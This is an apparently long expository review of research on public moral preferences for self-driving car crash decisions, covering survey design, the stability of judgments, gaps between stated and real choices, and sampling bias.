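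However, the software started each slider at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the answers they had just given, rather than in the middle. For someone who had spared the young, the age slider already leaned towards the baby, and leaving it there counted as agreement. More than 99 per cent of people moved at least one of the nine sliders, but only 190,862, about a third, moved the one that visitors touched least. Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people who had moved the slider in question and found the same pattern. That is a better test, but it doesn't fully remove the influence of the starting position, because people who adjust a suggested figure tend to stop too close to it.

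Many of the sliders started on the side of the young, so their final positions seem to be weaker evidence of a preference for the young. The starting positions seem to strengthen the result for status, because people who had favoured executives in the dilemmas had to drag the slider away from their own earlier answers to reach the middle.

### What "equally" tells a car to do

Bigman later returned to the subject in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025). The three argue that a car cannot carry out the instruction "treat them equally". They prefer the term "impartiality", which they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial with respect to sex if sex has no influence on it. Impartiality of this kind requires the car to ignore sex, but a car that must hit either a man or a woman still needs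 a rule for choosing between them.

A self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash could stay in its lane, choose at random or alternate from one crash to the next. All three rules are impartial, but they have different results. Staying in lane kills whoever happens to be in front of the car, without giving that person an equal chance of surviving. If three people are on one side and one on the other, choosing at random gives the three no better chance than the one. The rules can also give bad results when used alone. Suppose a car will kill both a mother and her child unless it swerves, and swerving either way will kill only one of them. Staying in lane would be impartial between the two but would kill both, so a sensible designer would first limit the car to the two swerves and then let it choose between them at random.

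Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman put these rules to 102 people. Each person answered nine questions, which paired a child with an elderly person, a doctor with a homeless person, or a man with a woman, and offered one of the three rules as a third option. The deaths were now explicit in the wording. In the doctor question, for example, the alternation rule meant alternating between running over the doctor, "killing the doctor", and running over the homeless person. People still chose the impartial rule 68 per cent of the time. They chose staying in lane most often (76 per cent), followed by random choice (67 per cent) and alternation (61 per cent).

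| Feature | Chose to ignore it, Bigman and Gray's second study | Chose an impartial rule, Paulo and colleagues | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equal |
| Status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equal |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favours the young |

The objection about the word "kill" therefore does not justify relying on the forced-choice results for sex and status. Under every wording that allowed people to say so, most wanted the car to ignore both. A designer who concluded from the Moral Machine's large effect for status that the public wants cars to consider it would be wrong about public opinion, whether or not that opinion is right. The evidence that people prefer to save more lives is much stronger. That preference was strong in the dilemmas and on the sliders, and it persisted in Bigman and Gray's first study, which offered an egalitarian alternative.

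Whether people want cars to treat young and old equally remains unclear. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77.3 per cent wanted equal treatment, and the figure fell to 61.1 per cent and then to 41.2 per cent as the third option became more explicit about what the car would do. With 102 participants, the last figure could easily be ten points out, but that would not close the gap. Paulo and colleagues suggest the difference in framing as an explanation and warn against comparing the figures directly. According to the reply by Awad and colleagues, people may have one stable preference that each method captures imperfectly, or they may have fragments of several preferences that have not yet settled. If they have only fragments, no wording will uncover the public's real view on age, because the public does not yet have one. A regulator would most want a clear answer on age, because it is the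 preference on which the Moral Machine's respondents and the German ethics commission most openly disagree.

### Judge, neighbour, buyer and voter

A survey can also vary the respondent's position in the scene. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* describes six online surveys from 2015 that asked US residents about cars that sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants said that it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

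*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* then asked what people would buy. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with another person, in some cases a family member. Even those who imagined a relative in the car rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint for morality. But when they rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice both passengers, the median answer was 19. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs.

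Participants in the fourth survey divided 100 points among several programs three times: by how moral each program was, by how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and by how likely they were to buy it. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for likelihood of purchase.

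Everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each person is tempted to ride in one that doesn't. Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma. Governments often make the better behaviour compulsory in such cases, as with vaccination before children start school, so the last two surveys asked about the law. Participants in the fifth gave the sacrifice a median morality score of 70 out of 100, but their average support for enforcing it by law stayed below 50 in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 if the government did not regulate the cars and 21 if it required them to minimise casualties.

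A rule that discourages people from buying self-driving cars could cause more deaths than it prevents. In an invented example, ordinary cars kill 100 people a year in a region, self-driving cars that protect their passengers would kill 20, and self-driving cars that minimise deaths would kill 18. Requiring the second kind of self-driving car would save two people a year. But if the requirement delayed the switch from ordinary cars by a year, 80 more people would die that year, and it would take 40 years to make up the loss.

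These surveys asked about much the same cars in four ways, and the answers differ. Which answers count as "the public's view" depends on why the public is being consulted. Someone who treats opinion as evidence of what is right should prefer the morality ratings, since self-interest distorts the others. A company that wants to know what customers will accept needs the answers about buying, although they concern a product that hardly existed. Anyone who thinks the public has a right to decide should look first at the answers about the law, where participants mostly declined to impose the rule they had called the most moral on everyone. The researchers warn that they measured opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue and that those opinions might not last.

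### Passenger, pedestrian and observer

Decisions about buying a car also involve money and habit, so a purer test of viewpoint is to show people the same crash from different positions and ask the same moral question. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, did this with 184 people in virtual reality. Each participant watched the crashes as a passenger, as an observer or as a pedestrian in one of the two groups at risk. Half saw a self-driving car and half a human driver. After watching both outcomes of a crash, participants said which was more acceptable and how confident they were.

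In most scenes, position made no clear difference. Participants generally preferred endangering adults to endangering half as many children, and they preferred endangering a small group on the sidewalk to endangering twice as many people in the road. When the car could avoid two pedestrians by hitting a parked van, nearly everyone wanted it to hit the van, including the people in the car.

The exception was a scenario on a cliff road, where the car had to endanger either its two occupants or two pedestrians. Opinion split almost evenly overall, but the odds of accepting the danger to the occupants were 5.3 times as high among observers as among passengers, and 3.6 times as high among pedestrians as among passengers. If 30 per cent of passengers accepted it, about 69 per cent of observers and 61 per cent of pedestrians would too. A designer who followed the majority would then send the car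 into the pedestrians after surveying passengers, but over the cliff after surveying either of the other groups.

In the scene with children, observers were among the least confident participants whichever outcome they preferred, at about 36 on a scale of 100. Participants standing beside the children averaged 72 when they thought it more acceptable to endanger that group. Having nothing to lose seems to have removed the observers' bias without making them confident, so a forced choice from an outside observer, such as a visitor to the Moral Machine, may conceal a good deal of doubt.

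Kallioinen and colleagues then ran a simpler version online with 368 people, in which swerving always endangered one person and staying in lane endangered between one and four. People largely agreed about self-driving cars, whichever viewpoint they saw the scene from. They found swerving clearly more acceptable once two people stood in the road, even if it endangered the car's own occupant. Their judgments of human drivers varied more by viewpoint. When avoiding the pedestrians meant hitting a freight train, people who saw the scene from the road tended to want a human driver to hit the train even to spare one pedestrian. People watching from above became clearly more willing to want this only when there were four pedestrians.

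Self-interest explains only part of these results. When swerving would kill another pedestrian, participants standing in the driver's path accepted it only if three people were at risk, themselves included, even though it would have saved them. Other participants accepted it with two at risk. Perhaps people find it easier to ask a driver to bear a danger than to pass it to a bystander.

Later work casts doubt on the agreement about self-driving cars, which would have suited anyone who wants a single public standard. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports four experiments on self-driving cars in which the preferred action depended strongly on whether people judged as passengers, pedestrians or observers. People tended to protect themselves even when the numbers clearly favoured the other side,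 though less so as more lives were at stake. A fifth experiment found no sign that a wish to give respectable answers had distorted the results. The virtual-reality study had only about 23 participants for each combination of viewpoint and driver, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. It seems safer to assume that viewpoint matters for self-driving cars too, at least when people inside and outside the car cannot both be safe.

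One proposed remedy is to have everyone consider the crash from both positions before answering. Kallioinen and colleagues cite a similar suggestion by Martin and others, who think it might remove the conflict between approving of self-sacrificing cars and refusing to buy them. The suggestion is reasonable because most people are pedestrians on some days and passengers on others. But a survey that followed it would measure something closer to a considered judgement than an intuition.

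### The same case on another day

Even with the options and the viewpoint fixed, a person may answer differently a week later. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to rate the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, on a seven-point scale. Each dilemma involved sacrificing some people to save others. On average, 49 per cent of ratings changed. Most changes were small, but between 8 and 20 per cent of participants, depending on the dilemma, crossed the midpoint and so reversed their verdict. Judgements about these dilemmas were no less stable than answers to other moral questionnaires.

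The most detailed evidence comes from decisions about kidneys. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the years of life the transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They invited participants to five sessions of 60 pairs each, usually about two days apart, and analysed data from the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

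Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, each time with the patients and features in a new order so that people would not recognise them. In one pair, the first patient is obese and has no children, no criminal record and no history of drinking. The second is of normal weight and has three children, two convictions for serious crimes and a habit of one drink a day. The other four features are identical.

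Response stability measures how often a person gives the same answer when the same case returns:

stability = (times the person chose their more frequent answer) / (times the case appeared)

The paper's formula defines stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that match their usual one, which fits the stated range of 0.5 to 1. The sentence introducing the measure describes the opposite, the share of answers that deviate from the usual one. Someone who attends four sessions sees each repeated pair eight times. If she chooses the first patient seven times and the second once, her stability for that pair is 7/8, or 0.875, and her instability is 12.5 per cent.

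Average instability in the study ranged from 6 to 20 per cent, depending on the pair. It was lowest where nearly every feature favoured the same patient and higher where some features favoured one patient and some the other.

Those percentages understate how unsettled some of the answers are. If a person departs from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, her answers on any two occasions will differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The measure also cannot come close to 100 per cent. Someone who tossed a coin at each of ten showings would give the more frequent answer about 62 per cent of the time on average, for an instability of 38 per cent, so an average instability of 20 per cent is about halfway to tossing a coin.

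### Close calls

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier, smaller studies that help to explain where the instability comes from. Participants answered the same kind of question in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. In the second study, people gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time for the three easy repeated pairs, and between 86 and 88 per cent of the time for the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

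Accidental choices can't explain much of this instability. After each choice in the second study, a window told participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back, which they did in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. Haste is a poor explanation too, although people in the driving simulator made more mistakes when they had less time. In one controversial pair, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for the usual choice.

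Boerstler and colleagues found better support for the idea that people waver over close calls. They used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then scored the patients using those weights. The closer two patients' scores were, the less stable the person's answers. This is a problem for anyone who fits a model to moral choices, such as a value-of-life model or a learned voting system, because the least reliable answers are also the most useful for working out where a person draws the line between one patient and another.

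A person may also change her answer while following a stable policy. If she regards two patients as equally deserving, she can pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without changing her view. A forced-choice question records this as instability, just as it records a preference for women when an egalitarian reluctantly picks a woman.

A further comparison suggests that one person's answers vary between sessions almost as much as answers vary between people. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, predictions from models of the same person in different sessions matched 79.6 per cent of the time on average, and predictions from models of different people matched 73.4 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only about 60 answers. When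 the researchers simulated respondents who always applied one fixed rule, the predictions matched 88.6 per cent of the time, which is still 9 points above the figure for real people across sessions. Fitting does not explain that gap.

### What averaging can repair

If individual wavering is pure noise, a large sample can still show which option most people favour, but it will understate their lead. Suppose that 70 per cent of people favour the first patient, and that everyone answers against their own view 14 per cent of the time. A poll would then show about 64 per cent for the first patient. The lead shrinks from 40 points to about 29, and a larger sample would only make the estimate of that smaller lead more precise. A designer who uses only the ranking loses little, but one who uses the size of an effect, such as an average marginal component effect (AMCE), would underestimate the preference.

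Majorities are less reliable when the vote is close. In one of the controversial pairs, participants chose the first patient 52.9 per cent of the time, with an average stability of 86.4 per cent. Boerstler and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of the majority in such a case. They advise against using studies that ask each question only once to set policy on matters as grave as kidney allocation. Their participants were few and mostly American, and people's answers about crashes may be more or less stable than their answers about kidney allocation.

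Averaging helps least when the machine is supposed to follow one person, such as a doctor who wants a decision aid that reflects her own values. Keswani and colleagues trained several models to predict participants' choices. They compared 153 people whose answers and fitted models both changed a good deal with 147 for whom both were fairly steady. A model trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everybody's answers, but that model did worse for all groups.

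Part of that difference is unavoidable. If a person gives the kidney to the same patient eight of the ten times a case is shown, a model that always predicts one answer for that case can't be right more than eight times. But in three of the four tests that Keswani and colleagues ran, the error for the unstable group also tended to grow with the number of questions since training. Constant random noise would make a model inaccurate but not steadily worse, so something about the way these people decided must have been changing over time.

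### Noise or a change of mind

People's answers can change over time without improving. Participants with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have grown tired and started looking only at the feature that mattered most to them, in which case a machine should follow their earlier, more careful answers. They also suggest that people may have worked out what they thought by making the choices, as often happens with unfamiliar questions, in which case it should follow the later ones. For people whose answers remained unstable, it might be best to follow neither set and wait until their views have formed.

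Two participants might begin by weighing children, crimes and years of life, and by the fifth session always choose the patient who will gain the most years. One may have decided, after some thought, that a scarce kidney should go where it will add the most life, while the other just wants to finish the survey. Their choices could be identical, and a model trained only on those choices could not distinguish the two participants, however many sessions the data covered. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. They asked participants who completed all five sessions to rank the features and describe how they had decided, and the answers did not always match the priorities their choices implied.

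## Whether people act as they say they would

A person can answer a survey question consistently and still act differently when the case is real. The judgement–behaviour gap is the difference between what people say is right, or say they would do, and what they do. Nearly all the data a designer could get from the public are answers about imaginary cases. If people's actions differ from their answers, the designer has to decide whether a machine should follow the answers or the actions, and that depends on why they differ.

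### Words, simulated acts and real ones

Researchers who study the gap between what people say and what they do compare judgments about a written case, actions in a simulation and actions with real consequences. Participants reading a written case can say whether pushing a stranger is acceptable or whether they would do it, which are separate questions. In a simulation, they move a joystick and nobody gets hurt. When the consequences are real, somebody suffers for their choice, or they at least believe that somebody will.

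Answers can mispredict a group, its individual members, or both. Suppose 50 of 100 people say they would press a button and 50 later press it, but only 25 of those had said they would. The answers predict the group total exactly but don't help predict who will press the button. Now suppose 60 say they would press it and 80 do, including all 60. The answers are 20 points too low for the group but still help predict what individuals do, since everyone who said yes pressed the button and only half of the others did. A manufacturer that wants one rule for a whole fleet needs answers that predict the group, while a machine that is supposed to follow one person's values, such as a doctor's decision aid, requires answers that predict what that person will do.

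### Pushing a stranger in virtual reality

The largest gap between text and simulation comes from the footbridge case. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 40 people, mostly women and all from a university's participant pool, to read the case or experience it through a virtual-reality headset. Among the readers, 20 per cent said that pushing the man was morally acceptable and 10 per cent said they would do it. Participants in the headset stood on the bridge with a large man and had ten seconds to push him with a joystick, and 70 per cent did. In a second study, with 60 members of the public, 10 per cent of readers said pushing was acceptable and 63 per cent of headset users pushed.

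The groups were small, but the difference is too large to be chance. Across both studies, 33 of 50 headset users pushed, while 7 of 50 readers found pushing acceptable. To test whether using a joystick encourages pushing, the researchers also gave one to people answering written dilemmas, and it made no difference. In the second study the headset users happened to score higher on a psychopathy scale, but in the first study both groups had the same average on the main part of that scale, and the gap between their responses was just as wide.

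But the simulation added things that were not in the text. The people on the track shouted for help. A voice told participants that they could save these people by pushing the large person, and that if they were going to push, they should do it now. The voice also said the choice was theirs, but some participants may still have taken the prompt as a hint about what the experimenters expected. And since the man was virtual, pushing him had no real consequences for anyone.

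The gap also seems to depend on the case. Francis and colleagues describe two earlier virtual-reality studies of the ordinary trolley case, with a switch. In one, a majority diverted the trolley both in text and in the simulation. The other found more utilitarian choices in the simulation. When most readers already choose to save the five, that share has little room to rise. The driving studies that compared text with a headset found much the same preferences in both, so a designer cannot apply a standard correction to every written answer.

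### Paying to spare someone pain

In the best-known study with real consequences, *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each participant £20 and introduced them to a second person, who was to receive electric shocks in another room. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken the shock, and the full £1 cancelled it. Any money left at the end would be multiplied by a random number, up to a maximum of £200. Participants watched the other person's hand react on what appeared to be a live video feed but was a recording of shocks given earlier.

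Participants inflicted more harm when the shocks were real than when they were imaginary. The 20 people in the real version kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. The 26 who only read about the experiment said they would keep an average of £1.53. The researchers had earlier asked 88 other people what participants would do, and 74 per cent expected them to inflict less harm when the shocks were real.

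Part of that gap comes from the form of the question. The written version asked whether participants would spend their £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep the money, with no option in between. The published average and spread are almost exactly what would result if two of the 26 had kept all the money and the other 24 had kept none. In the real version, people could spend part of the money, and on average they spent about 37p a round.

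A second study shows how much such details matter. FeldmanHall and colleagues first described the case more fully, then presented the imaginary choice on a computer over 20 rounds, and finally copied the real experiment with imaginary money and shocks. People said they would keep more money at each step. In the last version, 15 participants met the other person, felt a mild sample shock and kept about as much imaginary money as others had kept in the real experiment. A comparison this small could have missed a difference of a few pounds, but most of the original £11 gap disappeared while the money and shocks at stake were still imaginary.

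### Five mice or one

Neither experiment tests whether people will harm one to spare several, the usual choice in a crash dilemma, when the harm is real and they have nothing to gain. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, set up such a choice with mice. In a laboratory, each student saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the one. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

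Of the 192 students who had the cages in front of them, 16 per cent chose not to redirect an electric shock from five mice to one. Of 83 others who only read a description of the situation, 34 per cent said they would make that choice. Those with real cages in front of them were therefore more willing to harm one mouse to spare five than the written answers suggested.

The second finding concerned individual students, who had rated the utilitarian option in ten written dilemmas on a five-point scale one to two weeks before the experiment. In the group that only read about the mice, each extra point multiplied the odds of choosing to press the button by 2.14. In the group that faced the cages, the factor was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1, meaning no relationship. However, students who had approved more of the utilitarian options reported less doubt and discomfort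 about the real choice, and among those who pressed the button, they pressed it sooner.

The students may not have believed the choice was real. On average, they said afterwards that they had been 55 per cent sure no shock would come, but the experimenters had by then told them there was none, so hindsight may have raised the figure. Most had felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results.

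In one of four commentaries published in the same journal in 2019, Evans and Brandt pointed out that finding a relationship in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. The 95 per cent interval around the factor of 1.35 runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly and found it was not significant, though their test had less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

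Plunkett and Greene (2019) noted that the students had also rated the option of not intervening. The difference between the two ratings fell just short of significance as a predictor of the real choice (p = 0.077). They concluded that the data supported neither a link nor the absence of one.

In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) object that the subtraction discards information, because a student who rates both options highly gets the same score as one who rates both low. They also say that the real-life group was large enough to have a 97 per cent chance of revealing a relationship as strong as the one in the written version, but the uncertainty in their published result implies a chance of little more than half. They concede Evans and Brandt's main point, calling the study "far from conclusive" on whether written answers predict imaginary choices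 better than real ones. The students who only read about the mice also did so straight after the ten dilemmas, which could by itself have made their answers agree more closely.

The difference between 34 and 16 per cent still stood after the exchange, but it does not hold for every kind of harm. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) described an earlier experiment of theirs in which participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage lost a meal instead of five. Fewer people clicked when the meals were real than had said they would. Bostyn and Roets reply that the meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children gained no matter what the participants did, and that the loss would happen weeks later on another continent. These features may explain the reversal, but they also mean that nobody can say in advance whether written answers will overstate or understate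 people's willingness to act.

| Choice | What people said | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Push a stranger to save five (virtual, first study) | 10% would push | 70% pushed |
| Push a stranger to save five (virtual, second study) | 10% would push | 63% pushed |
| Keep money while another person gets shocks | £1.53 of £20 | £12.52 of £20 |
| Shock one mouse to spare five | 66% would | 84% did |
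| Take one child's meal to save five meals, British participants | 91% would | 80% did |
| The same, Chinese participants | 73% would | 49% did |

### Real shocks to people

The strongest evidence on individuals comes from a later experiment with human victims and real shocks. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues tested 794 participants in two studies. Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Each participant first answered written dilemmas, including a version of the trolley case. Two weeks later, the participant entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would get a painful shock unless the participant went up to the third, looked that person in the eye and pressed a button on their shoulder.

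The written answers moderately predicted what people did, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" and compares the answers to a rough sketch of the choices. This still improves on the mouse study, which had too few participants to rule out a link of this size. The first study varied how close the participant stood to the possible victims, and the second varied the victims' gender. Neither had a significant effect on the choice.

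Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again, with the same three people. About a third switched, mainly to share the pain more fairly. Bostyn reports that the first decision did not predict the second. This is consistent with two-thirds of people repeating their choice if one option was much more popular than the other. For example, if 79 per cent chose the same option in each round and the two choices were unrelated, about a third of people would switch.

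A third of participants chose differently when the dilemma was repeated. Many had a reason to, since somebody had already suffered, so the change need not mean their answers were unreliable. The standard written dilemma has no earlier victims, so a rule drawn from it leaves this consideration out. The omission would matter little for a car that meets strangers once, but a system that shares out burdens among the same people every week would need to consider who has already suffered.

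The victims in this experiment had agreed to take part, and participants may find it easier to shock someone who has consented. Bostyn and colleagues had used mice in 2018 partly because they thought human volunteers would distort a basic premise of the trolley case, that nobody consents. The harm was also minor, and the choice was between hurting one person and hurting only two, so the experiment differs considerably from a fatal crash.

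Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found a similar link over a much longer period. Dickinson recruited 301 people who had answered written trolley cases four to five years earlier. This time, they decided whether an on-screen trolley would destroy the $1 bonuses of people on one track or the other. Those who had always chosen the smaller loss of life in the written cases were 13 percentage points more likely to always choose the smaller loss of money. When Dickinson left out the scenarios in which one track was empty, the difference fell to 7 points and was only marginally significant. Dickinson describes the results of the mouse experiments, which Bostyn's group repeated in 2025, as mixed. Together, the studies suggest that written answers partly predict what people will do, but not well enough for a machine to treat them as people's decisions.

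### Emotion and reasoning

Dual-process theory, the most influential account of trolley judgements, has trouble explaining these results. It builds on Joshua Greene's idea that pushing a stranger off a footbridge triggers a strong emotional reaction and throwing a switch does not. The second process is slower reasoning about harms and benefits, which favours saving the greater number in both cases, but in the footbridge case the emotional reaction usually overrides it. Supporters cite brain scans and studies in which patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion approve of pushing more often than other people do.

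This theory predicts that stronger emotion will lead to fewer utilitarian choices. Yet heart rates rose in the virtual footbridge case, where far more people pushed, and people also made the utilitarian choice more often when live mice were involved. Francis and colleagues therefore prefer Cushman's rival theory, which allows for emotion about outcomes as well as actions. Plunkett and Greene reply that trolley cases were never meant to predict behaviour. They compare them to visual illusions, which help explain how sight works but do not measure how well anyone sees. If they are right, a weak link between answers and actions does not count against the theory, but designers also have no reason to treat the answers as predictions.

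Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, challenge an earlier step in the theory, the inference from people's choices to how they reasoned. Researchers usually attribute a choice to act to utilitarian reasoning and a choice not to act to a rule against harm. Quinlan and Cohen argue that this works only if people reason in no other way, each kind of reasoning always leads to the same choice, and nobody makes mistakes. If half the participants pull the lever, they could be utilitarians and the other half could be following a rule. But all the participants could also be choosing at random, or they could all be utilitarians who make mistakes half the time.

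The reasons participants gave in the shock experiment count against the first of those assumptions. Some did talk about reducing harm or refusing to cause it. Others thought the two people at least had each other, or that the person sitting alone had already been unlucky enough. Some didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate.

### Readiness to act

Quinlan and Cohen's argument also applies to the gap between what people say they would do and what they do. In the virtual footbridge case and the mouse experiment, people had to act to save the greater number, by pushing a man or pressing a button. They could therefore make more utilitarian choices because they were readier to act, without any change in how they weighed one victim against five. Psychologists call a general tendency towards one kind of response, such as acting or not acting, a response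 bias. Some newer models of moral judgement estimate this bias separately, but Quinlan and Cohen think those models still rely on the assumptions they criticise.

Reversing the mouse experiment would help to separate the explanations. The machine would be set to shock the single mouse, and pressing the button would send the shock to the other five. If people still pressed more often with live mice than on paper, they would be readier to act when the mice were real, whatever the outcome. If they pressed less often, they would be more concerned about the number of victims.

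The existing results limit how much a readiness to act can explain. People clicked the switch less often when the meals were real than when they were imaginary, so real consequences do not make people more willing to act in general. In Dickinson's experiment, which involved small sums of money, an extra bonus on the side track discouraged people from pulling the lever more than an extra bonus on the main track encouraged them to pull it, so they were still somewhat reluctant to intervene when the result was real.

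Even a pure response bias would leave a moral question open. Someone who hesitates to redirect a shock may be slow to act in general, or may believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. A designer has no reason to copy general slowness. But many philosophers share the belief about harm, and a designer who removed it from the data as a bias would in effect be rejecting it.

### Weakness or missing facts

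In the money experiment, participants who handled only imaginary money kept about as much as those who handled real money, though they had no real cash to tempt them. They may have got carried away by the game, or they may have thought that a partial payment was fair once they could make one. This finding counts against the explanation that people believe they should protect a stranger from pain but give in when they see the cash. If that explanation were right, their written answers would express their standard, their behaviour would fall short of it, and a machine that copied the behaviour would copy the failure.

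Participants in the fullest versions also knew more than readers did. Readers had only the words "painful but harmless" to go on, while these participants had felt a sample shock, which people in the real experiment rated at about 3 out of 10 for pain. Someone who had imagined agony could reasonably change her mind after feeling the sample, and her later choice would be better informed than her first answer. But the sample could also mislead her, because it was mild and anyone who kept all the money inflicted the strongest shock.

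In *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations*, a 2018 Medical Xpress report on the mouse study, Bostyn suggests that people answering a hypothetical question can pick the most socially acceptable answer because they don't have to live with the consequences. He thinks the pressure to do the right thing is much greater in real life. If he is right, the choices of the students who pressed the button reflected their convictions better than the answers of those who wrote that they wouldn't. This explanation is speculative, and it fits the money experiment badly, since few people would say that keeping £12.52 was the right thing to do.

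### What a better prediction is good for

Sütfeld and colleagues wanted rules for cars to come from choices made in conditions like those of a crash. The studies of the gap support testing people in a situation that resembles driving to predict what a driver would do, because every step towards the real money experiment brought imaginary choices closer to the real ones. But it doesn't follow that the car should do what the driver would do, since the most accurate forecast of a hurried driver includes her mistakes, and a more realistic simulator would reproduce them more faithfully.

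People's views may matter to a manufacturer because the public might reject self-driving cars. In that case, the manufacturer needs to predict how people will react when they hear about a crash, rather than how they would act themselves. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) observe that hardly anyone ever faces a trolley case but everyone judges those who do, and they call people "moral backseat drivers". People reading about a crash in the news are in much the same position as people reading a dilemma in a survey, so their survey answers about what the car should do may predict their anger better than anything they would do at the wheel.

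Białek and colleagues also think that written cases reveal what people believe the rules should be. That is some reason to treat a written answer as the better standard, even where it is the worse prediction of behaviour. But a rule that someone endorses after reading three sentences may depend on a factual mistake. If she changes her answer, the new one deserves more trust when she has learned how bad the injury is likely to be, and less when she is responding to a financial incentive.

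A researcher can investigate which of these has happened by adding the facts to the text first, then the setting, then the real stakes, and noting when the answers change. This locates the cause of a change, but deciding whether that cause is a good reason takes a moral judgement about, for instance, whether a stranger's pain matters less when it is mild and the reward is large. Asking the people who made the choice helps, but their reactions can be hard to interpret. Bostyn recalls that students who had pressed the button often seemed apologetic when they talked about it afterwards. They may have thought they had done wrong, or they may have been sure they were right and felt sorry for the mouse.

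## Whose answers are counted and how they are combined

A designer who relies on people's answers, rather than on what they do, must decide whom to ask and which aggregation rule, such as a mean or a majority vote, to use to combine the answers. Different choices can give the car different instructions even if nobody changes an answer.

### Too few people, or the wrong ones

Sütfeld and colleagues recruited 105 people for their driving simulator. If half of a random sample of that size gives a certain answer, the share in the whole population could easily be 10 points higher or lower. The usual formula for the margin is

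margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of people. This is sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the population it comes from. It is far larger for any single pair of obstacles. Participants hit the man in four of the five trials that set him against the woman, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

The Moral Machine had 2.3 million visitors, so its results have almost no sampling error. Its estimate of the preference for sparing the young, 0.49, has a margin of error of less than 0.002. But a large sample does not reduce selection bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't.

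Surveys about COVID-19 vaccination show how large this bias can be. In the spring of 2021, a survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week from US adults, and a Census Bureau survey about 75,000 every two weeks. Valerie Bradley, who worked on the analysis, explains in *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) that by May the two surveys overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 and 14 percentage points respectively. Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that a poll of 1,000 people came close to the official figures. Its organisers had taken care to match the population and had given tablets to people without internet access.

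An error of 17 points is about what a random sample of eight or nine people would produce. A large biased survey can also mislead more than a small one, because its margin of error is too narrow to include the true value. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues call this an instance of the "Big Data Paradox" in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*.

Researchers discovered these errors because health authorities had counted the doses. There is no official count of moral opinions, so the size of the Moral Machine's selection bias is unknown. Its visitors spared the younger group in about 75 per cent of the dilemmas about age. If the true figure for the public were 70 per cent, the estimate from millions of visitors would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 84 people.

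### Who visited the Moral Machine

About 586,000 visitors gave details about themselves, and 27 per cent of them were women. Most had been to college, and most were in their 20s or 30s. The simulator study had also recruited mainly men. The website reached about 22,000 times as many people, but it does not appear to have reached a larger share of women.

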